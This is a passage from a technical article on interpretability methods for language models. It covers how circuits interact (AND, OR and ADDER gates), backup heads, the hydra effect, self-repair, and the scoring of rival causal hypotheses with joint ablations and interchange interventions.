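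That paper's single-part interaction follows the restoration convention, but its interaction between two parts follows the removal convention. So when parts can replace each other, the first interaction is negative and the second is positive.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all five cases, the effects of restoring and removing the same circuit differed, by between 0.224 and 0.852. However, the removals used zeros while the restorations started from a corrupted prompt, so part of the gap may come from the replacement values.

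### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn these relations into a way of classifying edges. (They are a different group from the one behind *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) They treat each part of the network that receives several edges as a gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built a toy transformer with two heads to illustrate the three kinds. For the AND and OR gates, each head outputs 1. For the ADDER gate, the second outputs 1.5. These are the outputs, with the interaction term worked out from them:

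| Gate | Both heads active | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Noising finds every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, because corrupting any one of them changes the output. It can't find every edge of an OR gate, because when one input is corrupted, the other keeps the output unchanged. Denoising finds every edge of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate, because restoring one input doesn't change the output while the other is still corrupted.

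Under noising, a greedy search such as ACDC keeps only one of the two edges into an OR gate. It tests one edge at a time and leaves the rejected ones out. It rejects the first OR edge it tests because the second still works. With the first edge gone, the second looks essential, so the search keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which edge is kept. Gradient methods that estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place find neither edge.

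According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. If a network has ten OR gates with two edges each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits, all equally faithful. Two research groups could therefore propose rival circuits that differ at all ten gates without either group having made a mistake.

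Chen, Yang and colleagues separate the gates by finding one circuit with noising and another with denoising. They label edges that appear only in the noising circuit AND, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit OR, and edges in both ADDER. They tested the labels on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task, removing either one or two edges into the same part, 30 times for each part. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges changed the output considerably more than removing one.

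Part of this agreement follows from how the edges are labeled. An edge gets the OR label only if the noising search has left it out, and noising searches leave out edges whose removal has little effect. Removing two edges together is a better check, although an OR gate with three or more inputs would still work after losing two.

The paper's own account of greedy search also implies that some labels will be wrong. If the noising search keeps one edge of an OR gate and the denoising search keeps both, one edge appears in both circuits and is wrongly labeled ADDER. The same happens to AND gates with the two searches swapped. Methods that learn which edges to keep have the same problem, because they also keep only one edge of such a gate.

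Chen, Yang and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, which they call misalignment. Suppose the noising search keeps all 100 ADDER edges, but the denoising search, with a stricter cutoff, keeps only 60. The other 40 then look like AND edges. The researchers took a noising circuit of 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges. AND labels became unreliable when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and OR labels became unreliable when it was much larger, so they keep the two circuits the same size.

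Making the two circuits the same size is convenient but may be wrong. A network with 50 ADDER edges, 10 AND edges and 40 OR edges should produce a noising circuit of 60 edges and a denoising circuit of 90. Making the sizes equal would either drop real edges from the denoising circuit or add irrelevant ones to the noising circuit.

Combining the two directions improves completeness, which Chen, Yang and colleagues judge by the complement score. They compared noising circuits with combined circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks with three search methods. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing the noising circuits. The gap was largest for the gradient method, which misses OR gates entirely under noising.

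The combined circuits also varied less between runs than the noising circuits did. Across 30 random seeds, with 1,000-edge circuits for the Mary-and-John task, two noising circuits from Edge Pruning differed on about 90 more edges than two combined circuits did. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for the gradient method. Some of the disagreement between repeated searches therefore seems to come from arbitrary choices among interchangeable edges.

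Faithfulness barely changed, and Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better.

Among the gates found by ACDC, OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads (heads that detect repeated patterns) feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles. This fits the idea that parts with the same role can replace each other. However, the proportions of the three gate types depended on the search method, so they do not reliably show how common each type is in the network.

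### Interactions that fit none of the gates

The gates describe parts that help, but some parts help or hurt depending on which other parts are active. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split GPT-2 small's 144 heads into the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit and the other 118. To remove heads, they replaced their activations with values from a prompt that names three unrelated people. Removing the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, removing the other heads lowered it by 1.44, and removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The interaction was −2.52.

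The two groups have no heads in common, so shared parts can't explain the negative sign, and joint necessity doesn't fit either. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. The interaction is the difference between these two effects.

A positive interaction term can mislead in the same way. Head 10.7 is one of the heads that work against the right name, and removing it alone improves the logit difference by 1.25. Once S-inhibition head 8.6 has been removed, removing head 10.7 improves it by only 0.62. The damage from removing head 10.7 therefore rises from −1.25 to −0.62, an interaction of about +0.63. The term is positive because head 10.7 does less harm without head 8.6, not because either head can replace the other.

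A positive interaction is evidence of redundancy only if removing each circuit alone does little damage and removing both does a lot.

### Dependence on scale

The interaction term adds and subtracts scores, so it depends on the scale of those scores. Suppose the margin in favour of "Mary" over "John" is −1 + 2 + 2, where the −1 comes from the rest of the network and each circuit adds 2. The circuits contribute independently, and removing one has no effect on the other. Three common measures still disagree about them:

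| Measure | Nothing removed | Either one removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of "Mary", given the two names | 95% | 73% | 27% | +24 points |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0% | +100 points |

Accuracy makes an additive pair look perfectly redundant, because it doesn't change when the margin falls from 3 to 1. It can also make an additive pair look jointly necessary. If the rest of the network contributes −3 instead of −1, the margin is 1 with both circuits, −1 with one and −3 with neither. Accuracy is then 100%, 0% and 0%, and the interaction is −100 points.

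The logit difference is usually the best metric. The logits are nearly a weighted sum of the contents of the final residual stream, so the effects of independent contributions should be close to additive. They won't be exactly additive, because the network normalises the stream before computing the logits, so removing a large contribution changes how much the others count. Gong and colleagues checked for this by repeating their measurements with the normalisation factors fixed at their original values.

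A mild corruption of the prompt may not reveal an interaction that a stronger one would. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the interaction between a part and its surroundings is limited by how far the change of prompt moves each of them and how curved the network's response is between those states. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising and again by denoising. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the two rankings correlated at 0.919. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15.

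Some interactions do not depend on the choice of scale. For example, removing B might lower the score on a sentence when A is present but raise it when A has been removed. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher will preserve that reversal. Interactions without such a reversal need more caution, especially if accuracy is the only evidence.

### A puzzling three-edge chain

A result from Chen and colleagues shows how hard accuracy can be to interpret. They cut the edges common to their Mary-and-John circuits down to three, which form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. The middle edge supplies only the head's value input, which determines what the head copies, and not the inputs that determine where it attends. With every other edge set to zero, the model predicted the right name 86.7% of the time.

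They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Input → first MLP, and first MLP → head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| Input → first MLP, and head 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
| First MLP → head 10.7, and head 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

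The interaction for each pair of edges is about +68 points, which is characteristic of redundancy. The accuracies suggest that any two of the three edges are enough. The edges are successive links of one chain, but a simple chain can't produce these results. If the model depended on the chain, cutting any one link would break it, and cutting a second would have no further effect. If the model didn't depend on the chain, cutting all three links would be harmless. Three parallel routes wouldn't match the table either, because the model would still work after losing any two.

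Each part has other connections, so the real edges do not form a simple chain. The first MLP receives the outputs of the first layer's heads, and head 10.7 sends its output to later parts. With these side routes, the circuit could still work after one cut. It is less clear why every pair of cuts should have almost the same effect. Cutting the input to the first MLP alters a signal that nearly all later parts receive, while cutting the last edge removes only one head's direct contribution to the output.

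Additive contributions explain some of the pattern. If the margin is −3 + 2 + 2 + 2, removing one edge leaves 1, removing two leaves −1, and removing three leaves −3. Accuracy would fall only at the second removal, as in the table. But margins vary from sentence to sentence, so additive contributions would probably produce a more gradual decline than the real model shows. It still gets almost every sentence right after any single removal, gets about 69% wrong after any two, and gets almost no more wrong after the third. Chen and colleagues give only accuracies for these removals, so we can't tell from the table whether the first removal left the margin intact or eliminated most of it.

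The 31% is also well below the 50% expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues describe the model without the three edges as close to chance level. Even with just 200 test sentences, random guessing would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 31% is more than five standard errors below 50%. After two cuts, the model still has information about which name is which, but it usually prefers the wrong one. A general tendency to repeat names that occur often would have this effect, since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once.

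The result is more surprising because head 10.7 works against the right name in the intact model. In the isolated chain, only zeros determine where the head attends, so it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier words. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This may explain the 86.7%, but it doesn't explain why cutting two of these edges reverses the answers of a model that has all its other heads.

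Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable, and the single removals support this. They also found circuits that avoid all three edges when they searched on one sentence pattern at a time. But the table shows that removing two particular edges out of 32,491 can severely damage the full model's performance. When they removed the three edges from their earlier circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. So the evidence against a shared core is weaker than the evidence that no single edge is essential. Repeating the eight conditions with logit differences, corrupted-prompt values and independent code would take little work and would rule out a fault in how the software removes edges.

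### The cost of testing combinations

Comparing two given circuits takes four conditions, or eight if they overlap. Searching for interactions without a hypothesis takes far more computation. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and its edges form about 528 million pairs. The number of possible subsets doubles with each additional part.

Testing only pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three circuits are redundant and any one of them is enough. Removing any one or any two does nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0, the same as three irrelevant circuits. Only the triple removal reveals the dependence. The general definition handles this by subtracting everything that smaller combinations explain:

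three-way interaction = damage(A, B, C) − damage(A, B) − damage(A, C) − damage(B, C) + damage(A) + damage(B) + damage(C)

If the triple removal costs 70 and all the others cost nothing, the three-way interaction is 70.

Aghilar and colleagues analyse a similar case for restoration, using a function that outputs whether an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Knowing only one or two inputs gives no information about the output. Some standard pairwise scores are therefore zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving nonzero scores for pairwise interactions that don't exist.

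Aghilar and colleagues chose ten of the heads involved in the Mary-and-John task in a real network and tested all 1,024 combinations. For each pair of heads, they recorded the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy (their term for joint necessity) across every combination of the other eight. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. The duplicate-token head and the induction head scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so the relation between two heads can depend on which others are active. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both scored higher for synergy than for redundancy, although the paper summarises pairs with the same role as mainly redundant.

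Testing all combinations of the full 26-head circuit in this way would take about 67 million conditions. Gong and colleagues avoid this by choosing one set of heads in advance. They measure each remaining head's effect in the intact network and again after removing the chosen set. The change equals the sum of all interactions between that head and the set, including three-way and higher ones. With three heads in the set and 141 candidates, this takes 284 measurements.

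Using fewer measurements gives less detail, because opposite effects can cancel in the total. If one part of circuit A is redundant with B and contributes +30, while another part of A needs B and contributes −30, the total is 0 and the two circuits appear independent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest grouping parts by function to reduce the number of combinations. For two rival circuits, this would mean splitting each into a few groups, such as the heads that detect the repetition and the heads that write the answer, and repeating the four conditions for each pair of groups, one from each circuit. Three groups in each circuit would require 16 measurements: one with nothing removed, six with one group removed and nine with two.

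## Telling parallel pathways from backups

If a joint ablation shows that either of two circuits is enough for the task, the circuits may be parallel pathways that both carry the answer whenever the network runs, or one may be a backup that becomes active only when the other is damaged. If the circuits come from rival hypotheses, both hypotheses describe the network's normal operation in the parallel case, but only one does in the backup case.

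Suppose a later part of the network adds 7 units to the logit difference if it receives a signal from circuit A, circuit B or both. In one network, A and B each send a signal of 1. In another, A sends 1 and suppresses B, so B sends 0 while A works and 1 when A is removed.

| Measurement | Parallel pathways | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing removed | 7 | 7 |
| Score with A removed | 7 | 7 |
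| Score with B removed | 7 | 7 |
| Score with both removed | 0 | 0 |
| B's signal with A intact | 1 | 0 |
| B's signal with A removed | 1 | 1 |
| Score with A removed and B held at its intact value | 7 | 0 |

The first four rows are identical, so the interaction term is +7 in both networks. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to measure B's activity with A intact and again with A removed. Ablating B is not enough, because in both networks removing B leaves the output unchanged while A is intact and lowers it by 7 units once A is gone. The experimenter can use the last row to check that a change in B affects the output.

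If B writes straight to the output, its activity can be expressed as a direct effect. When the normalisation factor stays fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per part, and each term is that part's direct effect. The total effect of ablating a part also includes the responses of all later parts.

Because direct effects add up, two heads, A and B, that write straight to the output and never react to each other can't be redundant on the logit scale. Removing both lowers the logit by exactly the sum of the drops from removing each alone. If two heads that write straight to the output are redundant, something else must change when A is removed. Researchers have found cases where B contributes more, where a component that was opposing A weakens, and where the normalisation amplifies what remains.

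### Overdetermination and preemption

Parallel pathways correspond to what philosophers of causation call overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. Backups correspond to preemption, as when one stone breaks the window just before another would have. A common test counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Neither stone passes this test in either case, although in the preemption case the earlier stone plainly broke the window.

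Ablating parts one at a time applies the same test to a network. In the parallel case it misses both circuits, because each keeps working without the other. In the backup case it misses both B, which was idle, and A, which was producing the answer. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that methods of this kind predictably miss causes when several are independently sufficient. Mueller also warns that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. In the backup network, for example, removing A activates B, and B's activity then produces the answer, yet removing A does not change the answer.

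In the analysis by Chen, Yang and colleagues, denoising finds every edge of an OR gate. It works for parallel pathways because B's clean activation carries a signal, but it misses fully dormant backups. Such a backup sends 0 on the clean prompt, so restoring its clean activation restores no signal.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered backups by accident. To check that they had found all the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, they knocked out all three name movers at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. After the knockout, they searched again for heads that directly affect the output and chose the eight with the most influence.

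Some of these backup heads were already active in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of "John", and the last seemed to copy the subject of a clause.

Gong and colleagues later tested whether the eight heads were backups or parallel pathways by measuring their combined contribution to the logit difference with and without the name movers. The heads contributed +0.57 with the name movers intact and +1.68 with them removed, and the removal lowered the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The heads are therefore partly parallel pathways but mostly backups, since about a third of their eventual contribution was already present in normal operation and the rest appeared only after the name movers were removed.

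Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. This caused a further loss of 0.57, which confirms that the heads' response supports the answer. The loss is about half of the 1.11 rise in the heads' direct contribution, perhaps because other parts compensated in turn. The response also grew steadily as more name movers were removed, while randomly chosen heads showed no such trend.

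The backups respond specifically to the removal of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew, a documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage, and repeated the ranking after removing each of the 16 best matches instead. The figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

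Wang and colleagues designed a completeness test to detect alternatives missing from a circuit. They remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compare the two logit differences. If the full model keeps much more of its logit difference, it has something the circuit lacks. A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit failed the completeness test when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

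The 26-head circuit passed those versions of the test but was still incomplete, even with eight backups. A greedy search added heads to the removed set one at a time to widen the gap between the circuit and the model. It found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The completeness test cannot show whether a circuit is missing a parallel pathway or a backup. In both networks in the table above, removing A lowers the score of a circuit consisting only of A to 0, while the full network still scores 7.

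### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Backups can therefore arise without dropout, though it may still have contributed to those in GPT-2 small.

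McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer before and after replacing one layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their main example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

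McGrath and colleagues also found a second kind of compensation, which they call erasure. Late MLPs often push down the answer that earlier layers push up, and they push less when the earlier contribution is gone. If attention adds 10 units and an MLP removes 7 of them, ablating the attention layer lowers the total by only 3 units. The drop is small because the MLP no longer removes its 7, not because another component has taken over the attention layer's role.

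In the middle layers, backups and erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so this figure does not measure the strength of backups alone. Erasure's share grew with depth. Compensation matched the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The general term for such compensation is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it for a single head as

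self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Earlier studies had used narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablated head, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

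Some of the compensation involved no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by less and what remains has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales up what remains by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

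The choice of ablation affects how often normalisation amplifies the remaining signal. Among the tokens where one head in a smaller model mattered most, normalisation amplified the signal on 91% with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation explains little of that response.

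Rushing and Nanda also question whether "backup" describes a head or only its role on one task. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads can do the job, and the earliest to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Rushing and Nanda call the broader idea iterative inference, but note as evidence against it that some basic heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to be repaired.

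### Dormant parts or standing opposition

An ordinary ablation compares two states, A intact and A removed. It cannot show whether a later part switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to A's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between their normal one (a dose of +1) and their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value (−1). A dose of 0 is the midpoint. They then fitted a line to each later part's contribution:

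contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Most parts followed a line, whereas a switch would stay flat until some dose and then rise. Of 81 later neurons and other small components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that the part supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights and argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

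This is good evidence against a sharp switch, but it doesn't rule out backups. A negative slope shows how a part responds, but not whether it was helping or opposing beforehand. If removing the name movers counts as a dose of 0, Gong and colleagues' figures give the eight backup heads a baseline of +1.68 and a slope of −1.11. As a group, they would qualify as a counterweight even though they already contributed +0.57 to the right answer in the intact model. The lines also describe averages over many prompts, so switches that flip at different doses on different prompts could produce a nearly straight line.

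*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in one model, Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more. Copy suppression, in which heads make a word the model is already predicting less likely, almost disappeared.

In a further experiment, cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads left the backups' contribution about the same or slightly lower, although the copy-suppression heads did respond. The signal that activates the backups must therefore travel at least partly through other parts of the network, so cutting one connection between A and B is not a reliable test for a backup.

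### Two circuits that each work alone

Chen and colleagues argue that their two nearly disjoint circuits for the Mary-and-John task are not backups. They say backups are an exceptional response to damage, while both of these circuits are active in normal operation. Their main evidence is that each circuit has 100% accuracy on its own.

This evidence does not test the claim. Chen and colleagues ran each circuit on its own by setting about 96% of the network's edges to zero, a far larger intervention than the ones that activate backup name movers. The result shows that each circuit can do the task under those conditions, but not that either one does it in the intact network.

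Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under a linear approximation, there are so many possible sets of edges that at least two with little overlap must have nearly the same effect on the logits. However, two equally useless circuits would also have nearly the same effect. The theorem assumes that the circuits match the full model, and the counting doesn't prove it. The argument also doesn't show which edges are active on an ordinary prompt.

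The complement scores are harder to reconcile with the claim. Removing either circuit, A or B, leaves more than 90% of the other's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%. If A and B were redundant parallel pathways, the remaining one should still produce the answer, and if B were a backup for A, it should take over when A is removed. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence against coexisting independent mechanisms as much as against backups.

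One possible reason is that both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share. A few edges can be this important, since cutting any two of the three edges in Chen and colleagues' smallest circuit lowers the full model's accuracy to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using those three edges, it found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the full task. Circuits A and B very probably each contain at least one of the three.

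Those three edges cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' circuits for single sentence patterns avoid all three, so the complements of those circuits should include them, yet these complements scored only 48.0% and 49.2%. Any explanation based on shared edges would therefore have to involve others among the 96.

Another possibility is interference from the 30,140 edges that belong to neither circuit. They are inactive when B runs alone, but when only A is removed, they are all active and outnumber B's remaining edges by 25 to 1. Some of them may push towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiment, where the heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit helped the right name while the circuit was present and hurt it once the circuit was removed.

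Zero ablation could contribute to such interference. The search chose B's edges because they work when everything else is zero, but in A's complement they carry different signals and may have other effects. Zeroing 1,158 edges also puts the rest of the network in a state that no real sentence would produce. The complement might do better if A's edges carried average or corrupted-prompt values instead.

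A low complement score is also partly a product of the search, because the objective rewards circuits whose removal destroys the ability. The complement scores from 40 runs on this task were between 42.8% and 47.9%. An efficient way to satisfy the objective is to include a few edges that many routes depend on. The penalty for overlap would hardly prevent two circuits from sharing these edges, because it is divided by the number of edges in the network. Sharing 96 edges adds at most 96 / 32,491, or about 0.003, before weighting.

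The search objective explains why the circuits contain edges whose removal does so much damage, but not how the damage happens. It is compatible with all the other explanations. On the published evidence, shared edges and interference are both plausible, and two further runs would help decide between them:

| Cause of the low complement score | Accuracy of B's 1,193 unshared edges alone | Accuracy of the full network without A's 1,062 unshared edges |
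|---|---|---|
| B needs the shared edges | Low | High |
| The rest of the network interferes | High | Low |
| Both | Low | Low |

The run in the last column keeps all of B, including the shared edges, so missing parts of B could not cause a low score there. Repeating the run with corrupted-prompt values instead of zeros would show how much of any interference comes from the zeros. To check the influence of the search objective, one could remove random sets of 1,158 edges with the same distribution across layers. If this also lowered accuracy to about 46%, A's complement score would be weak evidence about A in particular.

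A separate experiment could test whether B is active in the intact network. It would measure the direct effect that reaches the output through B's unshared edges on ordinary prompts, first with nothing removed and then with A's unshared edges removed. A substantial contribution in both runs would support Chen and colleagues' claim of coexisting mechanisms. A contribution that appeared only in the second run would mean that B is a backup. If B contributed little in either run, it would be a route that works only when most of the network is switched off.

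## Scoring hypotheses on separate groups of inputs

Two circuits can also share a task by handling different inputs, so that each explains cases the other gets wrong. Their average scores do not show whether they do. Suppose hypothesis H1 succeeds on a share a of the test cases and H2 on a share b. The share on which both succeed then lies between two limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share on which both succeed ≤ min(a, b)

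With a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, H1 succeeds on 70 of 100 cases and H2 on 60. That makes 130 successes across 100 cases, so both hypotheses must succeed on at least 30 of them. Both can succeed on at most 60, since H2 succeeds on only 60. The averages are compatible with any overlap from 30 to 60 cases.

The range of possible overlap between two hypotheses narrows as their scores rise. If each scores 95%, they must both succeed on the same 90% to 95% of cases, and neither can succeed alone on more than 5%. If each scores 50%, they might succeed on the same half of the cases or on opposite halves.

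### The two-by-two table

Scoring both hypotheses on every case replaces the range with four numbers. If j is the share on which both succeed, H1 alone succeeds on a − j, H2 alone on b − j, and neither on 1 − a − b + j. For scores of 70% and 60%, these are three of the possible tables, each written as a row:

| How the successes relate | Both | Only H1 | Only H2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
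| Statistically independent | 42% | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| As much overlap as possible | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

In the top row, the two hypotheses together account for every case. In the bottom row, H2 adds nothing to H1, and 30% of cases remain unexplained.

Inputs where only one hypothesis succeeds may reflect a division of labour, especially if they share a feature that the other inputs lack. Inputs where neither succeeds may involve a mechanism that both hypotheses miss. Inputs where both succeed are harder to interpret, because the success could come from shared parts, redundant pathways, or inputs so easy that almost any circuit would handle them. Easy inputs can push the joint share above 42% even when the two mechanisms are unrelated.

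The table also shows how uncertain H1's lead is, because the lead depends only on the cases where exactly one hypothesis succeeds. With 200 cases and scores of 70% and 60%, H1 leads by 20 cases. If H1 alone succeeds on 20 cases and H2 alone on none, the standard error of the lead is about 2 percentage points. If those counts are 80 and 60, it is about 6 points, and the same 10-point lead could well be chance.

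The limits assume that each input is scored as a success or a failure, so they do not apply directly to an average faithfulness of 70%, which is not a share of inputs. To build the table, a researcher has to choose a pass mark, such as keeping at least 80% of the network's logit difference on a sentence, and should check that the result doesn't depend much on that choice. Faithfulness on a single sentence is also unstable when the full network barely does better than the fully ablated one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

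### When the case is a pair of inputs

For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), each case is a pair of inputs, a base and a source. In the earlier example of two hypotheses about the S-inhibition heads, each scored 70% on 100 swaps. Their table would have 45 joint successes, 25 swaps where only the first hypothesis succeeds, 25 where only the second does, and 5 joint failures.

Two hypotheses about the same place in a network cannot both succeed on a swap for which they predict different answers. If their predictions coincide on a share c of the swaps, the joint share is at most c, and therefore

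a + b ≤ 1 + c

In the model that adds X, Y and Z, one hypothesis is that some place holds X + Y, and another is that it holds Y + Z. For numbers from 1 to 10, the two hypotheses predict the same output on 6.7% of randomly chosen swaps. So if the first had an IIA of 70% at some place, the second could have an IIA of at most about 37% there.

This limit doesn't apply if the hypotheses concern different places. In the early layers of the adding model, Pîslar and colleagues found X, Y and Z in separate parts of the residual stream. All three hypotheses did very well on the same inputs, and all can be true.

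A failed swap also does not show which of its two inputs is the exception. If swapping from 4 + 5 + 9 into 1 + 2 + 3 fails, the network may be processing either sum unusually. To sort single inputs into groups, researchers have to test each one in swaps with many others.

### The largest group without exceptions

An early method looked for the largest group of inputs on which a hypothesis never fails. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a version of Google's language model BERT trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were logically complex, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Each hypothesis was that some place in the network holds the logical relation between two matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and that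 the network uses this relation to classify the pair.

They took 1,000 examples and ran all million ordered pairs as swaps. They then drew a graph with the examples as points, connecting two if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer. A set of points that are all connected to one another is a clique, so the largest clique is the largest group the hypothesis explains perfectly. They counted a clique only if at least one of its swaps should change the network's answer. Without this condition, a place that does nothing could pass, because when every example in a group has the same relation, no swap should change the answer.

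For almost every phrase tested, BERT had a clique that covered a substantial share of the examples. An LSTM, an older type of network, had much smaller cliques and was also much worse at the task, with 46% accuracy to BERT's 88%.

Pîslar and colleagues, including Geiger, who also worked on the earlier method, consider this test too rigid because a single failed swap disqualifies a group. A group of 100 inputs involves 9,900 swaps. If each succeeded independently 99.9% of the time, the chance that all would succeed is about 1 in 20,000. A hypothesis that is almost always right can therefore lack a large clique.

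A clique can also arise by chance. If 1,000 inputs were connected at random, with a 90% chance of a connection between each pair, the largest clique would contain nearly 70 inputs. With a 50% chance, it would contain about 15. A researcher needs to compare a small clique with those expected by chance before treating it as a distinct class of inputs.

### Combining hypotheses about addition

Pîslar and colleagues relax the test by letting different hypotheses cover different inputs. Their model adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, so it has 1,000 possible inputs. For each layer they considered seven hypotheses about what some part of the residual stream holds: X, Y or Z alone, one of the three sums of two numbers, or the sum of all three. They searched separately for the best location for each hypothesis, allowing each one 256 dimensions of the stream.

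Up to layer 4, the network holds the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum remains. In between, every hypothesis except the complete sum is only partly accurate. X + Y probably does better than the other pairs because the model can attend to X when it processes Y, but not to Z, which comes later.

Pîslar and colleagues infer from this partial accuracy that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore define a combined hypothesis, which assigns each input to one of the simple hypotheses. For example, they imagine a network that adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when X is greater than 6.

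To find out which inputs belong to which hypothesis, they build an evaluation graph for each hypothesis, again with inputs as points. Every two inputs allow two swaps, one in each direction. The connection between them has a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of any group of n inputs is then the average weight:

IIA of a group = 2 × (sum of the weights within the group) / (n(n − 1))

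The assignment then proceeds greedily:

1. The researcher sets a minimum IIA, such as 95%.
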